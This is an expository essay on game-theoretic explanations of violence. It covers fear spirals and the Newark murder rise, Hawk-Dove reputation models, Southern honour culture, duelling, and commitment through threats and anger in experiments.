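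The evidence that people attack out of fear is stronger than the evidence that they don't attack without it. A result of 1 in 26 is compatible with a true rate of almost 20 percent. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews many experiments of another kind, in which people pay to destroy someone else's money for no material benefit. So spite exists, though it seems to explain little of the behaviour in first-strike games. Participants in first-strike games also risked only small sums and couldn't walk away, whereas people in real quarrels often can.

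### A model of murder

O'Flaherty and Sethi (2010), in *Peaceable Kingdoms and War Zones*, extend the theory from whether people attack to how hard they try to kill. In their model, two men each choose before a dispute to stay unarmed, carry a weapon that kills an unarmed target with probability 0.2, or carry one that kills with probability 0.6. The first weapon is free and the second costs 1. "Weapon" includes skill and effort, such as practising one's aim or walking up close before firing. One man, chosen at random, may shoot first, and if his target survives, the target may shoot back once.

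A man who is killed loses 20 units of payoff. His killer loses *k*, which covers the risk of prison and his guilt, minus any satisfaction he gets from the death. Each man knows only his own *k*, which is positive for most people but negative for the few who would gain from killing. In the example, *k* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

The level of danger, *D*, is the probability that an unarmed man dies in a dispute. If a share *a* of men carry the less deadly weapon and a share *b* carry the deadlier one, then *D* = 0.2*a* + 0.6*b*.

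A man who carries a weapon of lethality *x* shoots first half the time and may kill his opponent before the opponent can fire. This lowers his own chance of dying by *xD*/2, which is worth 10*xD* to him. In return he has a chance of *x*(1 − *D*/2) of becoming a killer, at a cost of *k* each time. The benefit outweighs the cost if

*k* < 20*D*/(2 − *D*).

The deadlier weapon adds 0.4 to his lethality for a price of 1. It is worth buying if

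*k* < (20*D* − 5)/(2 − *D*).

Both limits rise with *D*. More danger makes more people arm, and more of them choose the deadlier weapon, which creates more danger. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that a person's incentive to do something grows as more others do it.

If *F*(*k*) is the share of men whose cost of killing is below *k*, an expected danger of *D* leads to an actual danger of

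0.2 × *F*(20*D*/(2 − *D*)) + 0.4 × *F*((20*D* − 5)/(2 − *D*)).

In equilibrium, people expect the same danger that their choices produce, so *D* must be a fixed point, a value that the formula returns unchanged. When the mean cost of killing is 1.03, there are three fixed points. The table compares them with a world in which each man is sure his opponent is unarmed.

| | Danger | Men with a weapon | Men with the deadlier weapon | Shootings per 100 disputes | Killings per 100 disputes |
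|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear of attack | 0.03 | 15% | 0% | 30 | 6 |
| Low equilibrium | 0.18 | 83% | 4% | 152 | 33 |
| Middle equilibrium | 0.23 | 94% | 10% | 166 | 40 |
| High equilibrium | 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 140 | 84 |

These rates are far higher than any real town's, even in the low equilibrium, so the example illustrates the mechanism but cannot be used to estimate the size of its effect.

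The middle equilibrium is unstable. If people expect a danger of 0.30, they arm themselves so heavily that the danger becomes 0.33. Expecting 0.33 raises it to 0.39, and it then rises to 0.50 and 0.60. If they expect slightly less than 0.23, the danger falls to 0.18.

Without fear, 6 disputes in 100 would end in a killing. O'Flaherty and Sethi call these killings autonomous. The murder multiplier is the ratio of the equilibrium number of killings to the autonomous number, similar to the spending multiplier in economics. It is about 5.5 in the low equilibrium and 14 in the high one. In both, most of the killers are men who would have harmed nobody if they had felt safe.

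If the mean cost of killing drops from 1.03 to 1.02, perhaps because the police have become slightly less effective, the low and middle equilibria disappear and only the one at 0.60 remains. This 1 percent change multiplies killings by two and a half, although shootings fall by about 8 percent because the first shot more often ends the dispute. Cheaper or deadlier weapons can cause the same jump in killings, and so can a greater fear of death, because the people who most want to live gain the most from shooting first.

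### Why danger persists

Restoring the mean cost to 1.03 does not restore the low level of danger. Everyone now carries the deadlier weapon and expects others to do the same, so nobody has a reason to stop. The high equilibrium lasts until the mean cost passes about 3.04, nearly three times the level at which danger began to rise. At a mean cost of 2.5, danger is still about 0.60, but beyond 3.04 it collapses almost to zero. Economists use the term hysteresis for a state that persists after the conditions that caused it have been reversed.

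Killing can also make later killing easier. A man who has bought a good gun and learned to use it can be just as deadly the next year without further spending or training. The people most reluctant to kill are the most likely to die, which leaves a more dangerous population, though prison removes some of the worst offenders. Men may also go on fighting to show that they are tough.

In most places, few people are close to arming themselves, so a little more danger changes hardly anyone's behaviour. O'Flaherty and Sethi call such places "peaceable kingdoms" and think it is no serious error to ignore fear there. In "war zones", where danger is already high, a given change in policing or punishment has a much larger effect than in peaceable kingdoms. Statistical studies that average over both kinds of place will therefore underestimate what better policing could achieve in war zones.

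A multiplier of this kind could also help explain the rapid rise in violence after 1960. A small weakening of deterrence might have been enough to set it off. But to show this, historians would need evidence that the extra fights came from fear of attack and not only from bravado.

The model implies that a billboard reading "Stop the killing" gives passers-by a reason to carry a gun, because it suggests that killing is common. Credible news that detectives are solving more murders should have the opposite effect, as long as everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. O'Flaherty and Sethi also suggest letting bars that ban guns stay open later, so that men who would kill only from fear could drink apart from men who would kill anyway.

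### Murder in Newark, 2000 to 2006

O'Flaherty and Sethi built their model to explain events in Newark, New Jersey, where murders rose from 58 in 2000 to 105 in 2006. At the national rate, the city would have had 16. Gun killings rose from 41 to 91, but recorded gunfire incidents rose only from about 603 to 690. In 2007 there were about 549 such incidents, fewer than in 2000, yet 84 people died. The share of gunshot victims who died rose from 14 percent in 2000 to 21 percent in 2006 and 24 percent in 2007.

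The model predicts that murders will rise much faster than shootings. O'Flaherty and Sethi estimated from police logs and autopsies that gunmen had become deadlier because they fired more shots, used larger calibres, and aimed better or stood closer. If one type of gun had just become cheaper, people would have had no reason to aim better as well. Police also attributed 36 murders to disputes in 2006, compared with 3 in 2000. Part of that increase may be due to better record-keeping, since the number of murders with no known motive fell from 27 to 11.

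O'Flaherty and Sethi point to a weakening of criminal justice as the original trigger. Between 2000 and 2006, arrests per murder in the surrounding county fell from 0.60 to 0.42, and the city's police force shrank by 8 percent. The number of state prisoners from the county fell by 15 percent between 2001 and 2006. They then consider several rival causes.

- **Drugs.** Surveys and hospital records showed no growth in drug use in the years they covered, and the gap between wholesale and street prices in northern New Jersey had narrowed on average, leaving less money to fight over.
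- **Guns.** The wholesale gun market is national, but most large American cities had no comparable rise in murder. The share of New Jersey suicides committed with guns, a common measure of how easy guns are to get, showed no upward trend.
- **Unemployment.** It was 8.0 percent in 2000 and 8.3 percent in 2006, and the better studies don't find that unemployment increases murder.
- **Overwhelmed police.** Robbery and aggravated assault had each fallen by about 30 percent, so detectives should have had more time for murders.
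- **Worse emergency care.** This should have raised deaths in every part of the population, whereas the increase was almost entirely among black men.

The argument about emergency care is weaker than the others. If most of the people shot were black men, anything that made gunshot wounds deadlier would have killed mainly black men. O'Flaherty and Sethi acknowledge that the argument about guns also has a gap. From 1998, New Jersey held gang members together in one prison, and the contacts they made there may have helped them get better weapons.

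The share of the rise that fear might explain depends on how strongly arrests, prisons and police affect murder. Using the highest estimates from earlier studies, the predicted number of murders for 2006, given the three changes, is 89, close enough to 105 that the difference could be chance. Using the lowest, it is about 67, and some other force must account for most of the increase. O'Flaherty and Sethi favour a modest multiplier somewhere in between, but concede that they have no direct evidence of one. The best support for their theory is that shootings became deadlier, which weaker punishment would not obviously cause unless people were also arming against each other.

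### Newark after 2006

O'Flaherty and Sethi expected murder to fall as suddenly as it had risen. They thought the fall might already have begun in early 2008, when Newark went more than forty days without a murder, its longest spell on record. The city had roughly 67 murders that year, about a third fewer than in 2007. But the number rose again to around 110 in 2013 and was still about 100 in 2015. It then dropped to about 70 in 2017 and about 50 in 2019. After changing little for several years, it fell to 37 in 2024 and 31 in 2025, the fewest since 1953.

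This path fits the model poorly. The drop in 2008 was as sudden as the model predicts, but it didn't last, and a city that had reached the low equilibrium should have stayed there unless conditions worsened again. The later decline lasted, but it took ten years and came in several stages, whereas in the worked example improvements have almost no visible effect until the threshold, and then nearly all the killing stops at once. The last stage also coincided with the national fall in murder, so its causes may not have been local.

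The rise had not been a single jump either. Newark had 95 murders in 2001 and 67 in 2002, before the steadier climb to 105. The theory could fit both the rise and the fall if the city is treated as many separate networks of acquaintances. Fear spreads only among people who have dealings with one another, so each network could tip suddenly, at its own time, while the city's total changed gradually. This is plausible, but the theory would then no longer predict a sudden fall for the city as a whole.

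Data on individual neighbourhoods or gangs could show whether killing stopped abruptly in each. Another test is whether shootings became less deadly. If men in Newark had armed themselves more heavily out of fear, the share of shootings that ended in death should have fallen along with the number of shootings as the fear receded. If only the number fell, policing that kept guns off the street or broke up quarrels early would be a better explanation than the end of a fear spiral.

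## Honour and fighting for reputation

Many killings start when two men quarrel over a jostle or a joke. Fear can explain why the quarrel turns deadly once both men expect violence, but not why neither backs down at the start. Most explanations for that involve the men's reputations.

### The Hawk-Dove calculation

In the biologists' standard version of the Hawk-Dove game, which appears in *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) and *Evolutionary dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games*, two individuals compete for a prize worth *V*. If both yield, they share it. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and injury reduces the loser's payoff by *C*. One individual's average payoffs are as follows.

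| | The other fights | The other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **He fights** | (*V* − *C*)/2 | *V* |
| **He yields** | 0 | *V*/2 |

Suppose a share *p* of the population fights. A fighter's average payoff is then *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*, and that of a man who yields is (1 − *p*)*V*/2. The two are equal when *V* = *pC*, so the equilibrium share of fighters is *V*/*C*.

If the prize is worth 2 and an injury subtracts 10, one man in five fights, and 4 percent of meetings end in a fight. Each man averages 0.8, compared with 1 if nobody fought. If the share of fighters rises above a fifth, fighters meet one another so often that yielding does better, and the share falls again. Leimar and McNamara note that everyone fights only if the value of the prize exceeds the harm from an injury.

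If the prize is instead a seat in a tavern, worth 0.02, only one man in 500 would fight for it, and two such men would meet once in 250,000 encounters. So the model predicts almost no fights over trifles.

### What an audience adds

Suppose Adam faces a series of challengers, each of whom wants something he owns that is worth 2. After each meeting, there is a 90 percent chance of another. Some men always yield, and people assume that anyone who yields is one of them. Challengers know only what Adam did last time. If he fought, they leave him alone, and if he yielded, they take what they want.

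Ben takes Adam's seat while others are watching. If Adam fights for it, he will lose 4.99 points on average, but he will keep his property at every later meeting, which is worth 18 points in total. If he yields now and always, he will lose his property every time. The seat is worth almost nothing, but Adam does better to fight over this small insult because the 18 points depend on how he responds.

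A longer future made peace easier to sustain in the repeated Pacifist's Dilemma, but here it gives Adam a reason to fight. If the chance of another meeting were below about 71 percent, he would do better to give up the seat.

The figure of 18 holds only if Adam can never recover a lost reputation. If he could yield today and restore his reputation by fighting the next challenger, yielding would leave him only 0.41 points worse off than fighting now. The pressure to fight over trifles is therefore greatest where people remember a single act of weakness for years.

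The anthropologist Richard McElreath developed a formal model of fighting for reputation in *Reputation and the evolution of conflict* (2003). Linquist's *Which evolutionary model best explains the culture of honour?* reports that McElreath showed that reputation can strongly affect how well people fare when their property is easy to steal and no law protects it. The argument requires potential thieves to know each man's record. Moritz's *A Critical Examination of Honor Cultures and Herding Societies in Africa* (2008) cites McElreath for the point that thieves from within the community are likely to know it, but objects that outsiders are not.

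More information about a man's reputation can weaken deterrence. In the model from *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, a reputation for fighting back can often evolve if challengers know only a man's last action, but it always breaks down if they can learn his exact strategy. This is probably because a man can deter challengers without fighting every time. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 10, a challenger loses on average once his victim fights back more than a third of the time. If people know the exact odds, a man who fights back 40 percent of the time deters challengers as well as one who always does, and he suffers fewer injuries. Others then have a reason to fight less too, until the odds fall too low to deter anyone.

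Once people have established reputations, they may fight less. *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?* describes an experiment by Przepiorka and colleagues in which volunteers repeatedly played a variant of Hawk-Dove. When they could learn one another's reputation for fighting ability, conflict eventually declined and a hierarchy emerged. But a show of aggression can provoke an opponent to arm. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* reports two experiments that varied how much it cost people to increase their power to hurt others. As predicted, aggression deterred opponents when this was expensive but not when it was cheap, though the prediction for a medium cost was wrong. If this holds outside the laboratory, a reputation for toughness protects a man less where guns are cheap.

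### Honour where authority is weak

A culture of honour is a set of norms under which a man must answer insults and wrongs with violence or lose standing. The psychologists Andrzej Nowak and Michele Gelfand and their colleagues used a computer simulation to study when such norms would spread. Their simulated people follow one of four strategies:

- **Aggressive** people attack anyone who looks weaker.
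- **Honour** people always fight back, even against someone stronger.
- **Rational** people fight back if they think they are stronger and otherwise surrender.
- **Interest** people call the police.

Each person has a strength, which fights use up, and a reputation, which is the strength that others think he has. A man who fights a stronger attacker gains reputation even if he loses. He loses reputation if he surrenders, and more if he calls the police. People whose strength runs out die, and the newcomers who replace them usually copy the strategy of someone nearby.

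The 55,000 simulations varied how often the police responded and how much strength people needed to survive. The honour strategy was common only where the police were unreliable. When they responded more than half the time, both honour and aggression became rare.

When police responded only 5 percent of the time, the strategies rose and fell in a cycle. Aggressive people spread at the expense of those who surrendered or called for help. Honour people then drove out the aggressors, but once few aggressors remained, rational people did better than honour people because they avoided hopeless fights. As honour people became rare, the aggressors returned. When the researchers removed the honour strategy, aggressors took over wherever the police were weak. When they fixed each person's reputation from birth, the honour strategy died out.

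The model thus predicts that honour norms restrain predators where the state does not, and stop being useful once it does. Early policing by the Canadian Mounties may have prevented such norms from developing. Nowak and colleagues also found that people have less confidence in the police and courts in countries whose constitutions contain more language about honour. This fits the model, but people who prize settling their own disputes might distrust even effective police. The simulation also assumes that calling the police is the most shameful response to an attack. That may be true where honour norms already exist, but the assumption makes the model less informative about how those norms begin.

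### Desperation and toughness signals

In the Hawk-Dove model, violence limits itself, because fighting becomes less attractive as more people fight. Du Buisson de Courson (2026), in *The desperation threshold*, argues that this is hard to reconcile with the enormous differences in violence between communities. In Chicago, for example, homicide rates between 1988 and 1993 differed more than a hundredfold between neighbourhoods. He and colleagues including Daniel Nettle built a model in which violence can also lead to more violence.

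In this model, a person may steal, submit to thieves or stand ready to fight. On average, theft leaves the thief worse off, since one thief in three is caught and heavily punished. But everyone has a "desperation threshold", a level of resources below which life becomes much worse. For someone already below it, a successful theft may bring them back above it, while punishment makes little difference. Desperate people therefore steal even when their victims may fight back.

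A thief looks over several potential victims and picks one who won't fight, if there is one. Readiness to fight is thus a "toughness signal" that diverts thieves to other people without reducing the number of thefts. The model's formulas give the following risks when a thief chooses among ten people:

| Share of people ready to fight | Risk to someone who submits | Risk to someone ready to fight |
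|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 65% | 4% |
| 99% | 96% | 9% |

The first person to become tough gains safety without risking a fight, since nobody else he meets will fight. As toughness spreads, tough people sometimes attack one another by mistake, and the resulting injuries discourage others from becoming tough. Injuries limit the spread of hawks in the Hawk-Dove game in the same way. But when nearly everyone is tough, thieves concentrate on the few who are not, which gives them a strong reason to become tough as well.

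In the simulations, once about 3 percent of people were desperate, everyone who did not steal was ready to fight. If that share then fell, the population remained violent across a wide range of shares at which an initially peaceful population would have stayed mostly peaceful. O'Flaherty and Sethi's model of murder shows the same hysteresis, but in that model men arm themselves because they fear being killed, whereas here they act tough because they fear being robbed.

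A little help for the poor may therefore have no visible effect on violence in a neighbourhood, while more help could end it suddenly. The model also predicts that a person's attitude to violence depends more on how poor his neighbourhood is than on how poor he is himself, whereas his attitude to theft depends more on his own poverty. Du Buisson de Courson cites the sociologist Elijah Anderson, who observed that better-off families in deprived neighbourhoods reluctantly taught their children the "code of the streets" to protect them.

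The model explains a climate of threat better than it explains a homicide rate, because everybody in it knows who is ready to fight, even if that person has never fought. Most tough people therefore enjoy the benefits of toughness without bloodshed. The violent state also lasts only while nearly everyone is tough, so even a few people who managed to stay peaceful together could tip the population back towards peace. Inequality matters in the model only if it makes more people desperate, although several studies link homicide to inequality itself. Du Buisson de Courson suggests that the threshold may rise when people see others living better.

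### Public insults and common knowledge

Suppose Ben insults Adam on an empty road, where future challengers may never learn how Adam responded. Adam loses about 5 points by fighting and his reputation is worth 18, so fighting makes sense only if others are more than about 28 percent likely to hear of it. It therefore makes sense at a crowded fair, where others are certain to hear of it.

A crowd also matters because it creates common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Pinker's book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025) is about how people use such knowledge to coordinate. Suppose thirty neighbours each hear privately that Adam backed down, and each thinks he is the only one who knows. One of them, Carl, wants Adam's hay but will take it only if he expects Adam's friends not to intervene. He thinks they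 haven't heard and still respect Adam, so he leaves the hay alone. If all thirty had watched together, Carl would know that the friends had seen Adam back down and that they knew the others had too. He could then reasonably expect them to stop defending Adam.

The same reasoning applies between Adam and Ben, since either could yield. After Adam backs down in public, both men expect him to back down next time, and each knows the other expects it. Adam may have to fight just to change that expectation.

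This could explain why veiled insults are less dangerous than open ones. If no onlooker can tell whether the others noticed an insult, Adam can laugh it off without appearing to yield. It may also explain why it helps when friends hold two men back, since each man can then claim he would have fought.

### The American South

The best-known evidence on honour comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who argued that a culture of honour accounts for the higher homicide rate among white people in the American South. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) reports three experiments comparing white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North with those who had grown up in the South. A man working for the experimenters bumped into students and called them "asshole".

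The insult had relatively little effect on northerners. Southerners were more likely to think that it had damaged their masculine reputation. According to the university's Institute for Social Research, they also showed more anger and had higher levels of testosterone and the stress hormone cortisol.

These students had no livestock to protect and little reason to expect to meet the stranger again, so their reactions look like a learned response to insults rather than a calculation of future gains. A norm learned in childhood could outlast the conditions that made it useful. But the experiment measured hormones and anger, not homicide, and Moritz reports that some critics doubt whether the South has an honour culture at all, or whether honour caused the difference between the students.

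Nisbett and Cohen's *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor* reports two further studies, on how other people judge violence over honour. In the first, the researchers sent American employers letters from a fictitious job applicant who had killed a man in a conflict over honour. Southern and western companies were more likely than northern ones to reply with understanding. In the second, they gave newspapers the facts of a stabbing that followed a family insult, and southern and western papers wrote about the attacker more sympathetically. These results are more relevant to the game than the hormone levels are, because they suggest that a southerner who fights for his honour faces less social disapproval than a northerner would.

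Nisbett and Cohen traced the southern norms to settlers from Scotland and Ireland who had lived by herding. A thief can drive off a herd overnight but can hardly steal a field of wheat. In places without effective law, a herder therefore gains by showing that he will fight over small wrongs.

The economist Pauline Grosjean tested this account against American settlement records. In a 2010 version of her study, she found that places where many Scots-Irish immigrants had settled by 1790 have higher homicide rates today, including killings by white offenders. The link was stronger in counties that had many pigs and sheep in the nineteenth century. She found no similar link for settlers of other origins or for other violent crimes. In the 2012 version, *A History of Violence: The Culture of Honor and Homicide in the US South*, she added that the effect appears only in the South and, more generally,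 where institutions were historically weak.

This is better evidence than a simple comparison of North and South, because it separates the effect of the settlers from the effect of the region. People of similar origin apparently kept their violent norms where the law was weak and lost them where it was stronger, as the simulation by Nowak and colleagues suggests they would. The evidence is still a correlation, and Scots-Irish settlers may have moved to remote districts that would have become violent whoever lived there. In that case, however, one would expect other violent crimes to show the same pattern.

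### Herders elsewhere

Wider comparisons partly support the herding hypothesis. *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor* reports that the descendants of herders around the world experience more conflict, especially retaliatory conflict, and emphasize revenge more in surveys and folklore. In a large archive of anthropological reports, Linquist found that aggressive reactions to insults were more common in herding societies than among small-scale farmers.

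Older fieldwork suggests that herding is only part of the explanation. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the anthropologist Robert Edgerton studied four East African peoples, each with farming and herding communities. Herders were more openly aggressive than farmers of the same people. But they resembled those farmers more than they resembled the herders of the other three peoples, so shared culture mattered more than how people made their living.

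A small study in the Peruvian Andes suggests that herders' aggression may come from the work of handling large animals, which could make people more assertive even if nobody is deterring thieves. Ralph Bolton and colleagues compared nine children aged five to seven who mainly herded animals with nine who mainly did farm work. All came from families that both farmed and herded, yet the young herders already differed from the others in personality, which the researchers attributed to their daily work. Eighteen children are too few to settle the matter, but the result shows that a difference between herders and farmers is not automatically evidence for a reputation game.

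Moritz accepts that individual honour can deter theft among herders such as the Sarakatsani of Greece, where thieves were often neighbours. He doubts that it works the same way where raiders come from another people. Among the Turkana of Kenya, elders banish thieves who belong to the group, and the community defends itself collectively against Pokot raiders, who know the group's reputation better than any one man's. The Fulbe herders he studied in northern Cameroon vary their response with the threat. They fight off raiding fishermen, flee from heavily armed robbers, take thieving former employees to the police and use social pressure against thieves of their own people.

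This objection narrows the herding hypothesis but fits the reputation model, since a man's reputation can deter only those who know it. However, personal honour also matters among the Fulbe. The anthropologist Paul Eguchi, whom Linquist quotes, wrote that a third of the prisoners in the provincial capital had stabbed to death someone who insulted their mother. If that figure is even roughly right, theft by outsiders cannot explain all the violence.

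### Why gentlemen fought duels

Duelling is harder to explain as protection against theft. Duellists were often wealthy men with access to courts, yet they risked death over insults, at an arranged time and under agreed rules.

The economist Christopher Kingston and the historian Robert Wright published a game-theoretic model of American duelling in 2010. In an article for the AIER, a free-market research institute, Wright says that among duels before the Civil War whose cause was recorded, few were about land or love and many were about creditworthiness, which people then often called honour.

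In the model, a lender decides whether to lend to a borrower. If the lender refuses, both get 0. If he lends, and the project succeeds and the borrower is honourable, the borrower repays the loan and both get 1. If the project fails or the borrower is dishonourable, the lender may lose his money and the borrower may lose his reputation. Under some conditions, the borrower is then better off restoring his reputation by fighting a duel.

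Wright mentions two such conditions, an underdeveloped credit market and a duel with an unpredictable outcome. Suppose a gentleman values his life at 100 and has a 10 percent chance of dying in a duel, so that fighting carries an expected loss of 10. An honest man who expects decades of loans worth 30 will fight to keep his good name, but a swindler who plans to borrow once more and disappear, for a gain of 5, will not. Lenders can therefore learn something about a man's plans from his willingness to fight. They would learn much less if the better shot always won, because a swindler with good aim would have nothing to fear. And if banks begin lending against land, so that a good name is worth only 5 to the honest man, he will refuse to fight too.

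In *The Duel of Honor* (2006), the economists Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed had argued instead that duelling was a screening device, a test that sorts people by a quality others can't see. In early modern Europe, powerful men filled public offices through patronage and could not easily supervise those they appointed. They wanted men who had invested heavily in their ties with polite society and so would lose a great deal if it cast them out. A challenge to a duel tested this, because a man who declined lost his place in society. If two men face the same risk of death, one whose social position is worth 30 to him accepts, while one whose position is worth 5 declines.

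Such a test works only if the danger is moderate. If the danger were equivalent to a loss of 40, even the well-connected man would refuse, and if it were equivalent to a loss of 2, both men would accept. Allen and Reed's theory also explains why many duels were fought over trivial insults, since almost any insult can serve as a test, and why gentlemen refused to duel with their social inferiors, who were not candidates for the same offices. Kingston and Wright's model explains these features less directly, because a merchant of low birth also needed credit.

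### Why duelling ended

Each theory implies a different cause for the end of duelling, which came later than much of the fall in elite homicide. If duels protected credit, they should have faded as banks, courts and written records gave lenders better information. If they screened men for office, they should have faded as governments began to appoint officials on merit.

Neither change matches the dates of duelling's decline well. London already had an advanced credit market in the eighteenth century, when English gentlemen still fought duels regularly. In the American South, the Civil War ruined much of the banking system, which should have made a man's personal credit more valuable, yet formal duelling largely disappeared afterwards. As for patronage, England's last fatal duel took place in 1852, but Britain did not open most of its civil service to competitive examination until 1870, and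 its army sold commissions until 1871. Prussia examined candidates for its civil service from the eighteenth century, but German officers kept duelling until the First World War.

Allen and Reed offer a reasonable explanation of why duelling lasted in Germany, where regiments still chose their own officers and so still had a use for the duel as a test. This makes their theory the better guide to where duelling lasted, but the theory doesn't explain why British officers stopped duelling while they were still buying their commissions.

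In both theories, what a man loses by refusing a duel depends on what other gentlemen think, and opinion can change faster than banks or civil services. Suppose a man loses 10 by fighting a duel and would lose 30 if all his peers shunned him for refusing. If the loss from refusing is proportional to the number who shun him, he fights as long as more than a third would shun him. If the share drops below a third, he refuses, and his refusal makes it easier for the next man to refuse, so a custom of this kind can survive for generations and then collapse within a few years.

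The end of duelling in the British army looks like such a collapse. In 1844 the army amended its Articles of War to say that honourable men could apologise for an insult and accept an apology. An officer who declined a challenge could now point to a rule that his fellow officers knew, and knew that he knew. But the amendment followed a public outcry over a fatal duel between two officers in 1843, so it may have confirmed a change of opinion already under way.

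## Commitment in threats and promises

A man who fights for his honour protects his later dealings. When he has none, his threats may be worthless, because revenge often loses him more than it recovers. Suppose Adam warns Ben that he will fight to get his sheep back if Ben steals it. If the two will never meet again and nobody else will hear what happened, Ben may have little reason to believe him.

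| | Ben's payoff | Adam's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ben leaves the sheep alone | 0 | 2 |
| Ben steals it and Adam lets it pass | 2 | 0 |
| Ben steals it and Adam fights | −3 | −3 |

Game theorists solve such a game by starting from the last decision and reasoning backwards. Once Ben has stolen the sheep, Adam gets 0 by letting the theft pass and −3 by fighting, so he will let it pass. Ben can work this out in advance. He expects 2 from stealing and 0 from staying at home, so he ignores the warning and steals.

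The game has another equilibrium, in which Ben leaves the sheep alone because Adam plans to fight. Adam never has to fight as long as Ben stays away, so neither man gains by changing his choice alone. The economist Reinhard Selten excluded such cases with a stricter condition, subgame perfection, which requires each player's plan to be the best one for him at every point the game could reach, including points it will not reach if everyone follows his plan. Adam's plan fails this condition because fighting is not his best choice once Ben has taken the sheep.

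Deterrence means preventing an act through the prospect of later punishment. Commitment makes that prospect believable by changing what a person will later be able or willing to do. Adam would not need to commit himself if he were strong enough to gain more than he lost by fighting to win the sheep back. He is not that strong, so he does need to, but only partly, because Ben will stay at home if he thinks Adam is more than 40 percent likely to fight.

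### Giving up the choice

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described commitment as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. The buyer can make this true by betting someone else $5,000 that he won't pay more. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather not buy. A seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

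Adam could likewise promise to pay his cousin 4 if Adam ever lets a theft pass. Letting it pass would then leave Adam with −4, which is worse than the −3 from fighting. If Ben knows this, he leaves the sheep alone and Adam pays nothing. But if Ben steals it anyway, Adam can offer his cousin 1 to cancel the promise, and the cousin should accept, because he gets nothing if Adam fights. If Ben foresees this deal, the promise won't deter him. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet and suggested betting with so many people that negotiating with them all would be impractical.

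A person can also commit himself by handing the decision to someone who will want to act. Schelling's ideal agent earns his pay or reputation by carrying out threats and suffers none of the losses that follow. Adam might leave his flock with a brother who enjoys fighting, or with a watchman paid for every thief he catches.

Big threats are hard to believe, so Schelling recommends dividing them into small ones. A man who might kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. Each punishment is small enough to carry out, and carrying out the first few makes the rest believable. Schelling also advises attaching threats to acts that everyone can see, such as carrying a weapon.

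Commitment is dangerous when both sides attempt it. If Ben has already sworn to his friends that he will bring home a sheep, and neither man hears of the other's pledge in time, they will fight even though both would have preferred to give way. Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, modelled this problem for two players who each hold part of a territory. They decide simultaneously whether to make an irrevocable claim to more. If only one does, he claims the most that the other would concede to avoid a fight. If both do, they fight. In this model, making fights more damaging can at first make them more common, because each side would concede more to avoid one, so a claim gains more. Further increases in the damage make claims rarer only when fights are already very damaging.

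### Anger that ignores the cost

Anger can commit a person to a threat without an outside arrangement such as a bet or a watchman. The economist Robert Frank argued that losing one's temper can therefore be an advantage. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises his theory that anger makes people punish a cheat regardless of the harm to themselves. The magazine Prospect recounts Frank's example of a farmer whose neighbour lets cattle stray into his wheat. Suing would cost more than the wheat is worth, so a threat to sue is more convincing from a farmer with a known temper than from one who weighs the expense. Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, presented a similar idea in his essay *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*.

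A bad temper protects a man only if others can recognise it beforehand. In the sheep game, suppose that anger makes hitting back worth an extra 4 to Adam. Fighting now brings him 1 instead of 0, so he will fight. If Ben knows about Adam's temper, he stays away and Adam keeps his sheep. If Ben doesn't know, Adam loses the sheep and a further 3 from fighting.

The usual test of whether people will pay to punish is the ultimatum game. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. By backward reasoning, the responder should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer almost nothing. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2025), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 percent on average and responders refused about one offer in six. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions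 and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers refused offers of 30 percent. Anger seems to be part of the reason. Battigalli (2025) reports in *Threats and Anger* that people's stated anger predicted refusals better than how unfair they thought the offer was.

But people do consider how much money they lose by refusing an offer. *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (List, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) used much larger sums than earlier experiments had, and found that refusals approached zero as the stakes rose. If anger worked exactly as Frank's theory requires, people would have kept refusing even when they lost more money by it.

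### Do threats make people angrier?

*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) tests the theory that a threat becomes believable by changing what the threatener expects. In one version of the game, the first player divides $20. He can share it, keeping $7 and leaving $13 for the second player, or grab $17 and leave $3. If he grabs, the second player can accept the $3 or punish him by reducing both payoffs to zero.

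They measure frustration as the gap between what a person expected and the most he can still get. Someone who expected $13 and can now get only $3 has a frustration of 10. His payoff from accepting is $3 minus θ × 10 × 17, where 17 is the other player's money and θ (theta) is his sensitivity to anger. Since punishing gives him 0, he punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. Someone who expected the grab has a frustration of 0 and accepts the $3. So the game has one equilibrium in which the first player shares for fear of punishment, and another in which he grabs and is not punished. A threat can move the players from the second to the first if both believe it will work, because the threatener then expects $13 and will be angry if he doesn't get it.

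In the experiment, 294 people at Virginia Tech played 20 rounds with changing partners. First players shared 58 percent of the time when second players could send messages and 41 percent when they could not. In the basic game, first players shared after 66 percent of threats and 46 percent of other messages. Second players punished 43 percent of grabs after making a threat and 18 percent after sending some other message.

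This supports the theory, but people may have threatened mainly in rounds when they already meant to punish. People also bluffed a good deal. When messages were possible in the basic game, first players put the chance of punishment at 60 percent on average, while second players put their own chance of punishing at 45 percent. Without messages, the two estimates were almost the same (41 and 38 percent).

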